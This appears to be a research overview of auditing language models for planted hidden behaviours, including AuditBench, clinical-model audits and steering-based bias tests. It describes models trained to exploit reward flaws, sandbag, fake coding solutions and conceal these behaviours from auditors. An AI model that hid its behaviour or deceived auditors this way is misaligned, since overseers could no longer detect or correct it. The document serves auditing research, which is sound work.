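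Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors with only black-box access will miss problems that are hard to reach with a prompt. Two blind tests in 2025 supported this argument, as Sheshadri and colleagues summarise the results. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this, and three of four human teams discovered the objective. Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. But both tests covered few models, and human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. AuditBench uses many more models and replaces the human teams with an AI agent.

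### The AuditBench models and the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, in four ways, producing 56 models. They trained half of the models on conversations, some of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which researchers had observed the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour. KTO also penalised answers that confessed, and it suppressed confessions more effectively.

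The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. In every setting it could chat with the audited model, and in all but the baseline it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times in each of 13 settings, for a total of 896 audits per setting.

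This scoring is lenient. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time. The real agent did not have the list, so its success depended partly on how easily it thought of the right hypothesis. Its success rate therefore can't be converted into bits of information. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the rate does not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

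### Success with different tools

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
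| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. User sampling has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and prefilling sets the first words of the reply. Marks and colleagues had already used the first two. None of the three improved on ordinary chat on its own, but they helped when a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the results to the agent.

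Most of the gain came from the models trained on documents. With generated prompts, text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits in the two groups of these models. The overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. This difference is unsurprising, because a model that has learned about a behaviour from documents is likely to reproduce parts of them when it continues a text.

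There were five white-box tools. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features with short descriptions, the logit lens translates activations from a middle layer into likely words, and an activation oracle is a model trained to describe activations in sentences. The other two used steering vectors to push the model towards honesty or confession.

On document-trained models with supervised training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same training, success was 34.4% with the tools and 33.5% without them. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained ones. The conversation-trained KTO models were the hardest to audit, and no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on them.

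### Why black-box tools can win

The data processing inequality guarantees that the activations from any single run carry at least as much information about the planted behaviour as the text from that run. But the tools in AuditBench used different runs. Three of the five white-box tools read activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts, while the best black-box tools generated many new prompts and let the agent suggest what to test.

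One planted behaviour is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. Suppose that activations on generic prompts carry 0.1 bits about whether a model does this, and that in a conversation with an Anthropic researcher, the activations carry 0.9 bits and the text 0.6. The inequality requires that the text carry no more information than the activations from the same conversation. It does not limit either amount relative to the 0.1 bits, because those come from other runs.

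In the actual audits, none of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour. User sampling with generated prompts led the agent to it in 15 of 16 audits of a document-trained model and 14 of 16 audits of a conversation-trained one. When the models wrote as the user, they often claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent an idea of what to test.

The agent also failed to use information it had. An extra tool cannot lower an ideal agent's success, so apart from chance, the drops to 30.9% and 22.3% must come from how the real agent used the tools. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated these false admissions. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. The agents with summaries found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for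 ordinary chat, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it without generated prompts. In another case, a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests in a model that faked solutions to coding tests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The usable information here is what this particular agent can extract within its budget.

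A better tool can change the ranking even when access stays the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a new version of honesty steering found the behaviour in about 83% to 91% of audits of document-trained models. In the same comparison, the original steering tool reached 35% to 39% and an agent without steering reached 42% to 44%. The new version is about as good as text completion with generated prompts on these models. The original benchmark's ranking therefore applies to the specific tools it tested and is weak evidence about the value of internal access itself.

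### A fairer comparison

To measure the value of internal access itself, researchers would give the same auditor the same prompts, replies, number of queries and amount of compute in two conditions, and add activations or weights in only one. In AuditBench, this would mean running the white-box tools on the generated prompts too. The test should also include models without planted properties, since a tool that makes an auditor suspect every model would otherwise look useful.

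Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, used a similar design with much smaller models. They trained networks to predict death after a brain haemorrhage from simulated patient data. Most of the networks had a planted relationship, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. GPT-6 Astra audited the networks with a tool that ran its calculations. The tool gave it the weights and the network's predictions in one condition, and only the predictions in the other.

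Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, 27 with access to the weights and 12 without, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Where the researchers tested a network both ways, the results were practically the same.

Without the calculation tool, the weights were much less useful. With the weights printed in its prompt, Astra found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but on networks of 3,457 weights it found the two-value relationship in only one of three runs. The weights determine everything the network does, so they contained the information, but Astra could not do the arithmetic needed to extract it.

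It makes sense that the weights added nothing once Astra could calculate, because the planted relationship was a property of the network's predictions, the network had only 20 inputs, and Astra could request predictions for any patients. The result doesn't extend to properties that no query can reveal, such as how a model would respond to further training.

### Clinical models trained on real patients

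A second study by the same researchers, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), used data from 19,435 stroke patients. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, to predict two outcomes. They kept the eight clean models and made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32:

- One copy underestimated the risk of a subgroup that made up 6% to 13% of patients. The flaw was large enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.
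- Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as age.
- The third had an abrupt step in risk at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or the time since the stroke began.

Astra audited each model three times, seeing only the model's predictions, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three audits of each model always agreed, so all three misses came from one of the 24 flawed models, the one with the smallest of the reversed effects. Counting each model once gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate.

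The researchers wrote a short program to find the flaws, and it found all 24. They knew which flaws to look for and gave the program a list of established risk factors, which Astra did not have. But Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the study does not show whether Astra would find an unexpected kind.

Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of these described real but small effects, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models, so a reported problem is little evidence that someone planted one. The order of the list was more useful, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it.

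In the small white-box part of the study, Astra also received the weights of the two clean neural networks and audited each network three times. It had to write a simpler formula that reproduced the network's predictions. Its formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in those predictions with the weights and 94.7% without. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this compares how well Astra described the networks, not how well it found flaws.

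Clinical models are also easier to query than language models. One reversed risk factor, unconsciousness, affected the predictions for only 1% of patients, yet Astra found the flaw in all three audits because it could query the model with any number of made-up unconscious patients. The clinical model has a list of 25 inputs to vary, but an auditor looking for a secret phrase in free text has no such list, which is why the worst-case query bounds can be much more pessimistic.

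### A bias that a prompt-based test missed

Internal access did help Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They tested small open models on four simulated decisions, including whether a loan applicant was a bad credit risk. For the black-box test, they stated the applicant's gender in the prompt and compared predictions for women and men.

For the white-box test, they computed a direction in the model's activations that represents gender, using texts with gendered language. They then gave the model each applicant's profile with the gender marked as unknown and changed the activations:

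h′ = h − (existing gender component) + λv

Here h is the model's vector for the profile and v is the gender vector. λ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The bias score is the slope of the model's prediction with respect to λ.

The table gives the scores for credit decisions in percentage points. A negative score means the model predicts bad credit less often for women. For the last column, the researchers left out the applicant's gender and added first names that are almost exclusively female or male.

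| Model | Steering | Stated gender | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Finance version of Llama 3 8B | −3.66 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

On Llama 3.1, stating the gender revealed almost no bias, but steering did, and changing the names then confirmed it. For the finance model, changing the names also confirmed the direction that steering had indicated. Changing names is a black-box test, so queries could have revealed the bias, but the first test used the wrong ones. Steering suggested a bias without anyone having to think of names. The sizes are harder to compare, because a steering score is the change per unit of λ, and one unit need not equal the difference between a woman's and a man's profile.

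Nobody planted these biases, so the scores can't be compared with a known answer. For credit decisions, the names provide a partial check. In a simulated trial, Cyberey and colleagues steered Saul-7B, a legal model, towards their representation of a Black speaker. This made the model much more likely to convict, with a score of 19.66. A vector from another dataset gave 4.62, while stating the speaker's race in the prompt gave −14.70, the opposite direction. Steering shows what a model does when someone changes its activations in a certain way, but ordinary inputs may never change them that way.

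These results weaken the claim that auditors need internal access to find hidden behaviour, since queries were often enough. They do not refute Casper and colleagues' broader argument, because an auditor with white-box access can still send every query that a black-box auditor can. The credit test also shows how an auditor can use internal evidence to choose better queries.

### Whether planted properties resemble ordinary ones

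Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted property a *model organism*, by analogy with laboratory animals. An audit's success rate on model organisms is an average over models that researchers made, and a commercial model may be very different from them.

Planting can make a property unusually easy to find. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), training on a narrow topic leaves traces that reveal the topic to anyone who compares the model's activations before and after. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours emerging during ordinary training may be spread more widely through the network. An outside auditor of a commercial model also usually has no earlier copy to compare it with.

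Planting can also make a property unusually hard to find, because researchers often train the model to deny it. The benchmark *Pando* (2026) tests how much this matters. Its models follow a hidden rule when they make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Some learned to explain the rule truthfully, some to give no explanation and some to give a false one. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were missing or false, methods that trace how small internal changes affect the answer improved predictions of the model's decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Other white-box methods helped little.

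The training method can change an audit's results even when the planted behaviour stays the same. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that conclusions about white-box tools depend strongly on the training method. Wang, Bau and Wallace investigated why in *How to train your model organism* (2026). They found that Pando's original training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation, and retrained 80 of them to follow the same rules with less damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

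Wang and colleagues planted biases about gender, age or race in medical models and audited 163 of them. Black-box audits tended to succeed more on models that mentioned the bias more often in their reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. All three white-box tools helped to find the race bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. Models with the gender bias showed less of it in their activations if they had kept more of their conversational ability, whereas models with the race bias showed more of it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge. An auditor therefore can't correct for artificial training by assuming that more natural models are always harder, or always easier, to audit.

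Planting a property can also introduce others by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an error in the training data for their KTO models caused some of them to continue past the end of their replies and invent the user's next message. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An auditor who noticed this fault would have learned that something was wrong with the training, but not which behaviour the researchers had planted.

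A planted property is more realistic if it comes from a mistake that can occur in ordinary training. In their study of simulated patients, Liu and Yang trained one network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as can happen when patients die at home. Using the calculation tool, Astra found the affected group in all six audits, three with the weights and three without. Developers of language models could run a similar test without planting anything, by asking auditors to find a flaw that the developers had already found after ordinary training but not disclosed.
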